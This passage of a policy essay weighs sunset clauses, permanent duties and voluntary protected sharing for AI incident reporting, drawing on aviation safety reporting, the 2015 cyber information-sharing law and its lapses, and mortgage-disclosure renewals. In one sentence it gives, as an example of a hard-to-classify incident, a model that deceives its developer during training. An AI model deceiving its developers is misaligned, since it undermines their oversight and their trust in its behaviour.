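| 2 years | None | 9 months |
| 3 years | 9 months | 21 months |
| 7 years | 57 months | 69 months |

Thierer's 18-month limit would leave legislators with almost no data, while the seven-year term in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give them around five years of it. Supporters of short terms want an early review because AI changes quickly, but collecting the evidence for that review takes about as long as it would in a slower industry.

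Whether nine to 21 months is enough depends on the type of report. If large developers had to send quarterly summaries of internal risks, as under the FRONTIER Act, each would send three to seven in that time. Twice-yearly audits starting a year after passage would add two or three per developer. That should be enough to show whether companies are complying and whether the questions on the forms are the right ones.

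Serious incidents are harder to judge because they may be rare. If they happened at random four times a year on average, and developers reported every one, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no reports in nine months. Over 21 months, the chance would be the same at a rate of 1.7 incidents a year. So if no reports arrived during the first term, legislators could rule out very frequent incidents, but they couldn't conclude that the danger was small or the reporting duty pointless.

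### What happened when the states tried it

Legislators might not look carefully at even good data. Gersen himself notes that they may give little thought to a measure precisely because it isn't permanent. In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) rejects the learning argument altogether and denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

American states tried the idea on a large scale in the 1970s. The campaign group Common Cause led part of a movement for laws that would end agencies and regulations unless they survived a periodic review. The first state passed such a law in 1976, and half the states eventually followed. According to Gersen, enthusiasm faded quickly. Agencies spent time preparing for the reviews and committees spent time conducting them, while the benefits seemed small or uncertain. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who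 wrote in 1982 that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

The record isn't entirely bad, and few people have studied it closely. Gersen also cites a 1984 study of Tennessee by William Lyons and Patricia Freeman, who argued that sunset laws led legislators there to review agencies more. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov describes a "dearth of empirical studies" about how legislatures use temporary laws in practice.

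Supporters reply that many of these deadlines were never serious. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt compared sunset laws across the states and found that the laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice. Sunsets on whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the size of the gains varied a lot from state to state. They write that without a credible threat, close review and clear accountability, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". These findings are associations, so the states with stricter sunset laws may have been better governed to begin with.

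The review of an AI reporting law would probably get more attention than the review of a typical state agency did, because the duty is new and controversial and would be reviewed on its own, not as one item on a long list. A deadline can produce a real debate when people care about the law. Gersen describes an intense fight in Congress over the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress extended the law for three months in late 2005 before renewing most of those parts in March 2006.

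But if Jones and Quandt are right, the threat of expiry has to be real, and legislatures do sometimes let laws end. Congress allowed the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons to expire after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Anyone who wants a fixed term for AI reporting has to accept that the duty may expire even if the reports were useful.

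## The case for a duty with no end date

Lawmakers can avoid losing a useful reporting duty by leaving out the end date. California and the European Union did this, and so did Obernolte and Trahan when they wrote the reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act. Kysar, the legal scholar who rejects the learning argument for end dates, wants lawmakers to presume that a law should continue until they decide otherwise. Like others who defend this choice, she doesn't claim that the rules should last forever. She writes of "lasting" laws instead of "permanent" ones because a legislature can still amend or repeal them.

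The case for AI reporting with no end date rests on four claims. A record of incidents becomes more useful as it grows. Developers and officials invest less in a reporting system that may soon end. An end date lets opponents end the duty just by blocking a vote to renew it. And lawmakers can correct a bad rule without letting it expire.

### What a longer record adds

A long record matters most when the events are rare. If incidents happen at random, the uncertainty in a count is roughly the square root of the count. A count of four incidents in one year is therefore uncertain by about two, or 50 percent. After 25 years at the same rate, the count would be about 100, with an uncertainty of about ten, or 10 percent.

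Detecting a change in the incident rate also takes years. Suppose developers have four reportable incidents a year and the rate then doubles to eight. An analyst would need about 23 incidents from before the change and 45 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the doubling from random variation at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is nearly six years of reports on each side of the change, so a three-year law would expire long before anyone could reliably detect it.

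If the starting rate were 20 a year, though, about 14 months on each side would be enough. The definition of a reportable incident also has to stay the same throughout, which is hard when lawmakers keep revising the list. And reports about 2027 models may be little help in understanding 2035 models.

This argument also has a gap, because a law that Congress renewed on time every three years would provide the uninterrupted reporting that a long record needs. A lapse could damage the record, since developers might no longer have the logs if a later law ordered them to report what had happened in the meantime. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about late renewals than about end dates themselves.

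### Building a system that may soon close

Kysar argues that temporary laws disrupt planning because the rules change unless Congress acts. In its 2007 annual report, General Electric warned investors about a tax provision due to expire in 2008, even though Congress had extended it all four previous times.

An AI developer would face a similar problem with tools for detecting and reporting incidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring software costs $3 million to build and saves $800,000 a year in staff time. It would pay for itself in three years and nine months, so a developer that expects the duty to end after three years would not build it. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the duty will be renewed for another three years, the expected saving rises from $2.4 million to $3.6 million, and the software is worth building. An end date therefore discourages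 investment less when renewal looks more likely.

Outside auditors would have a harder decision because the June draft guaranteed them only about two years of work, which isn't much for a new firm. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the similar audit market under the FRONTIER Act "will take years to set up".

Low investment could then distort the renewal debate. Kysar notes an argument that companies may respond too little to a temporary environmental rule if complying is costly and renewal looks unlikely. Legislators would judge the rule by behavior that a lasting rule might have changed. With AI, the first term might produce thin reports, even if no developer was hiding anything, because nobody had built good detection tools. Congress might then conclude that reporting doesn't work. But Kysar accepts that it is unclear whether temporary provisions consistently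 raise or lower investment.

The Cato Institute is otherwise wary of regulation, but it shares the worry about building something that soon closes. In its review of the June draft, it warned that government licensing of auditors could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator. It also saw a planned study of open-source models as a possible first step toward regulating them. Yet it suggested that the three-year end dates might be the greatest concern, because they left the new system exposed to "volatile political winds".

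The Cato Institute wanted rules that companies could plan around. Eight days after the draft came out, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' use of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company cut off every customer to be sure it complied. Cato criticized the order as ad hoc and hoped that published requirements would replace such decisions. Its concern covered the whole draft, including the limit on state laws, so it doesn't specifically endorse permanent incident reporting.

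### Who has to find the votes?

The argument about votes is probably the strongest of the four. Kysar points out that letting a law expire is much easier than repealing it, and she cites Calabresi's complaint that sunset clauses shift the force of inertia to the opponents of regulation.

In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. If a reporting duty has no end date, 41 senators can protect it by blocking its repeal. If it has an end date, its supporters need 60 votes to renew it. A duty with 41 to 59 supporters therefore lasts only if it has no end date. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the new Senate. If all Democrats supported AI reporting and all Republicans opposed it, Democrats could block a repeal but would be four votes short of a renewal.

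Supporters also have to get a vote scheduled. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September, according to Saxena.

Kysar adds that repeated deadlines benefit lobbyists, who keep their clients, and legislators, who keep receiving contributions. She quotes a member of Congress explaining why a group of tax breaks never became permanent: "I'd lose all my friends!" A few large AI developers could organize much more easily than the general public. At each renewal, they might offer to drop their opposition in return for a longer deadline or a shorter list of incidents.

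But those same tax breaks are evidence against the claim that an end date gives opponents a veto. Congress nearly always renewed them, and a 2003 article that Kysar cites found that only one had expired in 25 years. Congress was less consistent in later years, and let five of the 21 due to expire in 2008 lapse. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* concludes that legislatures mostly "rubber-stamped" extensions under the sunset laws of the 1970s.

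This evidence applies poorly to AI reporting. Companies lobbied to keep their tax breaks, whereas some developers may lobby to end a reporting duty. Leaving out the end date also shifts the veto to the duty's supporters, who could use 41 votes to keep a useless duty in force.

### Changing a duty without ending it

Kysar also thinks that legislators can't choose a good end date in advance. Ideally, a law would expire when its burdens began to outweigh its benefits, but nobody knows that date when the law passes. If lawmakers set no end date, they can change the law once they see a problem.

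Her example is a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States. Congress wrote the ban into law in 1993 and removed it from the law in 2008, after scientists agreed that such travel posed no health risk. Congress can therefore correct a lasting law, but doing so can take 15 years. An AI reporting rule could become badly outdated in much less time.

Another reason for doubt is that it's far easier to amend a law already up for renewal than to pass a reform bill from scratch, according to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But the post opposes giving every program an end date, partly because people come to rely on some programs. Kysar herself, in *Dynamic Legislation* (2019), starts from congressional gridlock and examines devices that make policy easier to change.

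Frequent renewals also take time a legislature could spend on other work. Kysar cites a study in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. One AI law would add little to that burden, though a dozen with different end dates might add more.

### How much of this carries over from tax law?

In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2011) find Kysar's argument compelling for tax but think she applies it too broadly. Many of her examples are tax cuts that Congress made temporary to make them look cheaper in official budget estimates. A reporting duty costs the Treasury very little, so its sponsors would have no such motive. But her point about inertia doesn't depend on tax, because the same voting rules apply to any ordinary bill.

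Kysar, a leading critic of end dates, relaxes her presumption against them for emergencies and experiments. An emergency law has a natural end date, and the groups that lobbied over it may drift apart once the crisis is over. AI doesn't fit that description well, since nobody can say when its risks will end and the developers will still be there to lobby. The exception for experiments fits better. Trahan wanted a law that would produce data before Congress settled on permanent rules, which sounds a lot like an experiment. A first AI reporting law might therefore qualify for an end date even under Kysar's approach.

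### Two investigation boards

Some people who want lasting oversight cite the transportation and cyber safety boards to argue that an institution survives if Congress writes it into a statute. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in the Department of Transportation Act of 1966, and the board opened in 1967. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made it fully independent of the department, and it still investigates crashes.

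The Biden administration established the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under Executive Order 14028 to analyze major cyber incidents (SecurityInfoWatch, *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). On January 20, 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of all the department's advisory committees. He cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" in a memo quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that had hacked nine American telecommunications firms.

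SecurityInfoWatch reported that this dissolved the board, while Cybersecurity Dive reported only that the memo had put the board's future role in question. Either way, the board had no members and couldn't investigate anything. In March 2025 the department announced that it would close several advisory committees outright, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

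The two boards' histories are consistent with the claim but can't prove it, because the boards differed in more than their legal basis. The transportation board investigates crashes, which are hard to hide, and it can subpoena evidence, which the cyber board could not do. Congress may also pass statutes mainly for bodies that already have wide support, and that support could explain both the statute and why the body lasted.

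Other cases point the opposite way. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, was created by statute in 1972 but closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it. President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States by executive order in 1975, and it lasted 32 years before Congress put it into statute.

A body created by statute is harder to end than one created by executive order. One official could remove all the cyber board's members with a memo, whereas ending the transportation board would take an act of Congress or a refusal to fund it. But this comparison doesn't show the effect of leaving out an end date, since a statute can have one too, as the June draft's provisions on CAISI did.

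A permanent duty also would not guarantee that anyone reads the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who receives them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A Secretary who disliked the duty might leave the post empty.

### Duties that outlive their use

The most serious objection to open-ended duties is that they pile up after they've stopped being useful. In June 2017, for example, the White House Office of Management and Budget was still clearing away reporting requirements for the Y2K bug, which governments had feared would make computers that stored years as two digits fail on January 1, 2000. Its memo M-17-26 withdrew several of these requirements, along with dozens of other old instructions to federal agencies.

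These requirements applied to government agencies and carried no fines, so they were weaker than the reporting duties in AI laws. But they remained in place for 17 years because nobody had removed them. Similarly, if the amount of computation used in training stopped being a useful sign of danger, developers could have to keep filing compute reports that were of no use to officials.

Defenders of lasting duties can reply that officials removed the Y2K requirements without needing a sunset clause, and that making every rule expire to find the obsolete ones can cost more than it saves. Kysar cites a 1978 newspaper report that Colorado spent $212,000 reviewing agencies under its sunset law and saved $6,810 by closing three small ones. That is only one state's early experience, and reviewing a single AI law would be much cheaper.

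The objection also applies less to incident reports than to quarterly risk summaries. A developer must prepare the summaries whether or not anyone finds them useful, but it files an incident report only if an incident happens. If AI incidents became very rare, a duty to report them would produce little paperwork. The developer would still have to watch for incidents, but it would presumably want to do that anyway.

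## The case for voluntary sharing under legal protection

A third group doubts that compelling AI developers to report produces much useful information, whereas supporters of a fixed term and supporters of a lasting duty both assume that the law should compel it. A company can describe an incident as briefly as the law allows, or decide that it doesn't meet the definition, and officials will often have no way to tell. This group argues that companies disclose more, and sooner, if nobody can use what they disclose against them, so it would put legal protection and useful feedback ahead of penalties. If this group is right, the expiry of a reporting duty matters much less than the expiry of the protection.

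The main American evidence comes from aviation and cybersecurity. Pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since the 1970s. Companies share information about cyberattacks under a 2015 law, which has lapsed twice. The government's automated sharing system had already lost about two-thirds of its participants before the first lapse.

### Why a company might keep quiet

Suppose a company cares only about money. A report costs it some staff time, *e*, and adds *L* to what it expects to lose through lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity. In return it gets some benefit, *B*, such as warnings about similar incidents elsewhere, and it avoids the risk of a fine for not reporting. If *p* is the chance that officials discover an unreported incident and *F* is the fine, the company reports when

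*B* + *pF* > *L* + *e*.

California's maximum fine is $1 million. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent, the expected fine would be $100,000. If a report would add $500,000 to the company's expected legal costs (*L*), the company would save money by keeping quiet. Both the 10 percent and the $500,000 are invented for illustration. The state could respond by raising the fine or hiring investigators. It could also keep the report confidential and bar plaintiffs and regulators from using it. That might reduce *L* to almost nothing, and the existing fine would then be enough. Protection may also speed up reporting, since a company that fears a lawsuit will want its lawyers to check every sentence of a report before sending it.

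Without a fine, though, even a company with complete legal protection reports only if *B* is greater than *e*. A voluntary scheme therefore has to give companies something they want, because legal protection only removes a reason not to report.

Lawmakers can also combine protection with compulsion, as Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program on April 30, 1975, according to the FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021), the circular that sets out its rules. But pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting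 the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't punish pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works like this:

1. Somebody notices a hazard or makes a mistake and sends NASA a report. Most reports come from people who work in aviation, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, but anyone can file one.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. They include retired controllers and mechanics, and both active and retired pilots. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA forwards it to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached.
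3. NASA removes the identifying details from every other report and sends the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.
4. The FAA may find out about the mistake in some other way and open a case against the pilot. The pilot can then produce the slip, and the FAA waives the penalty if the case meets certain conditions.
5. NASA publishes what it has learned and sends it to the FAA and the aviation industry, as the FAA's *AC 00-46E* (2011), an earlier edition of the circular, explains.

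The waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA gives up only the sanction and can still find that the pilot broke a rule, according to Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's summary.

A voluntary scheme can last for decades and grow. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports in 50 years, an average of about 3,800 a month, and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

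Those totals don't measure coverage, and even the people who run such programs can struggle to explain why the numbers change. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a smaller voluntary program for 292 aviation organizations, where reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The review suggests winter weather had raised the January figure and safety had since improved, but it also says lower participation may have contributed.

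### How far the pilots' example carries over to AI

The waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA enforces many rules, so in this respect their voluntary system depends on a strict compulsory one. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may face a suspension whether or not he reports it, so he loses nothing by reporting and may avoid the suspension. AI developers have far fewer rules to break. A state could offer to waive penalties under its AI safety law, but a developer that had broken no rule would gain nothing from the waiver.

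NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation also leaves out the most serious events. Its promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents, which aircraft operators must report to the National Transportation Safety Board under a separate rule. Three of the four incidents on California's list involve death, injury or very large property damage, so they are more like plane crashes than minor pilot errors. The aviation record is therefore good evidence for adding a voluntary scheme for near misses to a reporting duty, but much weaker evidence for replacing the duty.

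Anonymity would be harder to provide, too. A report about a misread runway sign could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report about a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could have come from only a few companies. If it described an unusual test or failure, people in the industry could probably guess which company. NASA's reports come mostly from individuals, so the closest AI equivalent might be a confidential channel for a developer's employees. An engineer is harder to identify than a company, though she may still have to reveal her employer's trade secrets to explain what went wrong.

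California already has part of NASA's arrangement, because the office that receives incident reports can't sue over them. But that office may pass the reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 contains no promise to waive any penalty, so a developer has less reason than a pilot to trust that reporting is separate from enforcement.

### The 2015 law on cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers protection to companies instead of individuals. Congress passed it the year after hackers attacked Sony Pictures, an attack that, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, demonstrated that foreign governments were willing to target private companies. The act gives a company that shares information about cyber threats several protections:

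- Nobody can hold the company liable for sharing the information in the ways the act authorizes.
- Companies can exchange it with each other without breaking antitrust law.
- The public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests.
- The government can't use it against the company in regulatory proceedings.

In return, companies must remove personal details that aren't directly related to the threat before sharing information. The protections are strongest for information sent through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels.

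The information companies share is mostly "indicators", technical signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious website. An indicator describes the attacker, so a company can share it without admitting to a failure. An AI incident report often describes something the developer's own model did, so if companies won't share indicators under legal protection, they are unlikely to volunteer incident reports.

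### Two lapses in the protection

The act's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, before Congress had renewed it. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the first lapse from October 1 to November 12, when Congress extended the protections to January 30, 2026. They then lapsed again until February 3, when Congress renewed them to September 30, 2026, and made the renewal retroactive.

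Retroactive protection covers a company that shared information during the gap, but a company deciding on February 1 whether to share could only guess that Congress would provide that protection. Information from before a lapse is safer. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) notes that the expiry clause exempts information obtained under the act before the end date.

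President Trump signed a temporary funding law on September 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The law prevented a third lapse of the cyber protections by moving their expiry from September 30 to December 11. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) described the extension as a relief to organizations worried about another gap, though industry groups had asked for a long-term renewal.

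A long-term renewal has bipartisan support, but the main obstacle is Sen. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

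The House of Representatives put an extension of the cyber sharing law through 2035 into its annual defense bill, along with a new definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked the negotiators in a November 1 letter to keep the extension. But the Senate hadn't started debating its own defense bill, because a July vote to begin had failed over unrelated issues, 50–46 with 60 votes needed, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported. So legal protection with an end date can be delayed by disputes unrelated to information sharing, much as a reporting duty can.

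### What anyone measured during the lapses

Most claims about the lapses are predictions. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned that without the protections companies might be less willing to share, and that the market for some cyber security services "may collapse". Officials who run the government's sharing system had expected that the volume of sharing would likely fall. The business associations wrote that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the act provides. These people know the subject, but the associations were also lobbying for a renewal, and none of the statements includes measurements of what companies did.

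The closest thing to a measurement is the impression of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks. In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more. Members of his group had already chosen to share, so they were probably among the last companies to stop.

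Daniel did notice other changes over the same year, which he blamed on cuts in staff and money. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was sending out fewer alerts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun adding context to only some of the software flaws it catalogs. By his account, these cuts had done more visible damage than the loss of legal protection.

There seems to be no published count of sharing during either lapse, and a count would be hard to interpret. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, and the second lasted only from a Saturday to the following Tuesday. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections soon, in which case a short lapse wouldn't show what they would do if the act ended for good.

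A permanent expiry would also end the act's requirement that inspectors general, the government's internal auditors, report on sharing every two years. Congress might then have less evidence about whether ending the act had been a mistake.

### Participation fell before the law expired

The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run since 2016. Participants connect their computers to the agency's server, which passes on indicators automatically. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) tracked the service through 2024, and the legal protections were in force throughout.

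| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal partner that had shared about nine million of them stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cyber security platform that joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the collection reserved for federal agencies.

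Those percentages come to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection. The two figures are so close that the new platform may have sent the same indicators to both collections, in which case the official total counts them twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million the year before.

So the volume figures mostly reflect the decisions of two very large contributors. An AI scheme with only a few developers would have the same weakness. If its largest contributor left and later came back, the scheme would look like a success even if nobody else had changed their behavior.

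Participation fell by 65 percent both inside and outside the federal government between 2020 and 2024. The number of non-federal participants dropped from 252 to 87, and the number of federal participants dropped from 52 to 18, although the White House had told agencies in 2016 to take part. Government agencies have much less to fear from lawsuits than companies do, so a weakness in the legal protection probably doesn't explain why they left. More likely, something about the service put off both groups.

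### Why participants left

The inspector general's main explanation was that the agency had done too little to recruit and keep participants. An earlier review in September 2024 had called for a strategy to do this, but the work was still unfinished a year later. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* gave much the same explanation in its coverage of the earlier review.

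Agency officials also said that federal organizations had no dedicated funding for the work and that many security products handled the required data format badly. Participants told the agency they could handle the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out the ones relevant to their industry. The agency shut down the old version of the system in May 2023 and may have lost some participants that never moved to the new one.

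The joint report by the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General also includes complaints from the departments that received the information. The Commerce Department said many indicators lacked the context to judge whether they were still relevant. A Treasury security team said information from the agency reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active. In terms of the earlier formula, taking part required real effort but brought little benefit.

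Companies also still feared legal trouble. The Justice Department reported that some thought sharing could raise antitrust problems, even though the act exempts it from antitrust law. Others worried that cooperating with law enforcement would bring regulatory consequences. Yet senior prosecutors couldn't recall a single criminal case in which they had used information shared under the act as evidence. The protection may have worked better than companies believed, but companies that don't trust it will behave much as if they didn't have it. NASA has had decades to earn pilots' trust by keeping its promises.

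This suggests that protection alone may not sustain sharing. But the figures cover only the automated service. Companies can send information to the government in other ways, or exchange it with each other, and still get the act's protections. Some may have left the service for something better, so total sharing might not have fallen. The private participants who gave feedback to the DHS Office of Inspector General called the service an effective tool, although only 10 of the 135 participants it approached replied.

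Supporters of voluntary sharing can also point out that compulsory reporting has been slow to produce results. Bureaucracy Times reported that the cyber incident reporting rule Congress ordered in 2022 missed its October 2025 deadline and had been under White House review since October 1, 2026. The voluntary system, whatever its flaws, was already passing on millions of indicators while officials were still drafting the compulsory one.

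However, neither the pilots' system nor the 2015 act replaced a reporting duty, so neither shows what happens when compulsory reporting becomes voluntary. A developer whose duty has just expired may see reporting as a burden it has escaped, while pilots filing with NASA had no reason to see it that way.

### Voluntary schemes for AI

The 2015 act already covers some information about AI. If hackers use a model to break into a bank, the bank can share the technical signs of the attack. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The act fits other AI incidents badly. For example, a model that deceives its developer during training isn't obviously a cyber threat, so a developer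 that disclosed it might not be protected.

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, relayed experts' concern that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. It listed long-term liability protection among 16 options for policymakers.

The Treasury Department's new Gold Eagle initiative already depends on the act. It brings companies and government agencies together to find and fix software vulnerabilities, because AI systems are getting better at exploiting them. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the program would be "fundamentally at risk" if the 2015 act expired, Federal News Network reported. This is another prediction from people who wanted a renewal, but if it is right, a short extension to December is a poor basis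 for a program that needs companies to commit staff and share information about their weaknesses.

The G7 group of wealthy democracies has a broader scheme, the Hiroshima Process reporting framework. It asks AI developers to answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers under each company's name. Unlike pilots, who report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, these companies describe their safety practices in public, so they have strong reason to present themselves well.

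Twenty organizations took part in the first cycle, according to the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also telecom companies that are not among the leading model developers, so the number of participants is a poor measure of coverage. A better measure would be how many of the leading developers file again in later cycles, after the launch publicity has faded. Even full participation wouldn't provide incident reports, because the questionnaire covers a company's general practices.

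The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, 2026, has fewer members but includes several of the most important developers. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might well uncover incidents that a company would prefer to hide, but if the auditor reports only to the company's board, the government won't learn of them unless somebody passes the report on.

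The accord is also legally unenforceable, so a company that breaks it faces no fine. Because it isn't a statute, it can't stop a court from admitting a company's disclosures as evidence. A developer that discovered an embarrassing incident would have neither the pilot's protection nor California's threat of a penalty as a reason to report it. It might still report the incident to protect its reputation, or because its staff thought it was right, but those reasons existed before the accord.

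## Whether legislatures renew reporting laws on time

Supporters of a fixed term expect lawmakers to review the reports before the end date and decide whether the duty should continue, while supporters of an open-ended duty expect lawmakers to be too busy or deadlocked to act in time. Both have happened with older reporting laws. Congress set end dates for laws covering mortgage lenders and chemical plants, and the British government set one for a reporting rule on how quickly large companies pay their bills.

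### Mortgage lenders in the United States

The U.S. Congress found that some banks had contributed to the decline of certain areas by failing to offer enough home loans there, and it passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act in response, as part of *Public Law 94-200* (1975). The act made lenders disclose the number and value of the mortgages they made or bought each year, broken down by census tract (a small area used in population counts) or ZIP code. At first, lenders only had to keep the figures at their offices for anyone to inspect. This was a looser obligation than the AI duties, but bank regulators could enforce it.

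The act was due to expire four years after it took effect, or June 28, 1980. It also ordered the Federal Reserve Board to study whether lenders outside metropolitan areas should publish the same figures. That study was about widening the law, and Congress couldn't have learned from it whether the existing disclosures did any good.

A House subcommittee held hearings in April 1980, about ten weeks before the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act was due to expire (House Banking Committee, *Home mortgage disclosure act extension amendments*, 1980). The renewal became law on October 8. The U.S. Code (2014), the official compilation of federal statutes, lists no shorter extension in between, so the act had probably lapsed for more than three months. The public may not have lost any data, because lenders published annual figures.

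Congress used this renewal to improve the law by telling a council of bank regulators to combine the lenders' figures every year and publish tables comparing lending across neighborhoods by income, racial makeup and age of housing. Supporters of a fixed term hope for this kind of revision, though this one came late.

The next deadline was October 1, 1985. Ahead of that date, the Woodstock Institute, a Chicago research group, wrote *The Impact of HMDA on Credit Availability in Chicago Neighborhoods*. The paper called the census-tract figures "an invaluable tool" for monitoring lenders. But Congress passed a six-week extension, then a series of other extensions, instead of another full renewal.

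| End date | New law signed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1980 | October 8, 1980 | Apparently 102 days late |
| October 1, 1985 | October 8, 1985 | 7 days late |
| November 15, 1985 | November 15, 1985 | Same day |
| December 16, 1985 | December 26, 1985 | 10 days late |
| March 17, 1986 | March 27, 1986 | 10 days late |
| March 15, 1988 | February 5, 1988 | 39 days early |

The table omits nine extensions between April 1986 and December 1987. In all, Congress moved the end date 13 times in just over two years. The notes in the U.S. Code list no other change to the reporting rules during that period, so the extra deadlines did not lead to any revision.

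Congress passed the early extensions of the disclosure act in bills that also extended much larger programs. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-120* (1985) mostly extends mortgage insurance, rural housing loans and flood insurance, and it extends the disclosure act in a single sentence. The House passed it on September 20, but the Senate didn't vote until October 2, the day after the disclosure act's end date. The legislative history in the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-219* (1985) shows that in December both chambers voted after the deadline had passed. The disclosure act's extensions seem to have been late because the housing programs' extensions were late, and there is little sign that anyone opposed the act.

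Congress repealed the end date on February 5, 1988, according to Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 2811*, an entry in a legal database. Since 1989, lenders have had to report on loan applications as well as completed loans, and the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination* lists further expansions of the law in 2002 and 2010.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) took effect in 2007 to keep terrorists from stealing or blowing up dangerous chemicals. A facility that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals first had to tell the government what it had on site by filing a report called a "top-screen". Crossing a quantity threshold triggered this report, much as it triggers a compute report.

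The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then used the quantities and concentrations to decide which sites were high-risk. By 2023 it had put about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities in that group, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Those sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, admit inspectors, and arrange for staff with access to sensitive areas to be checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

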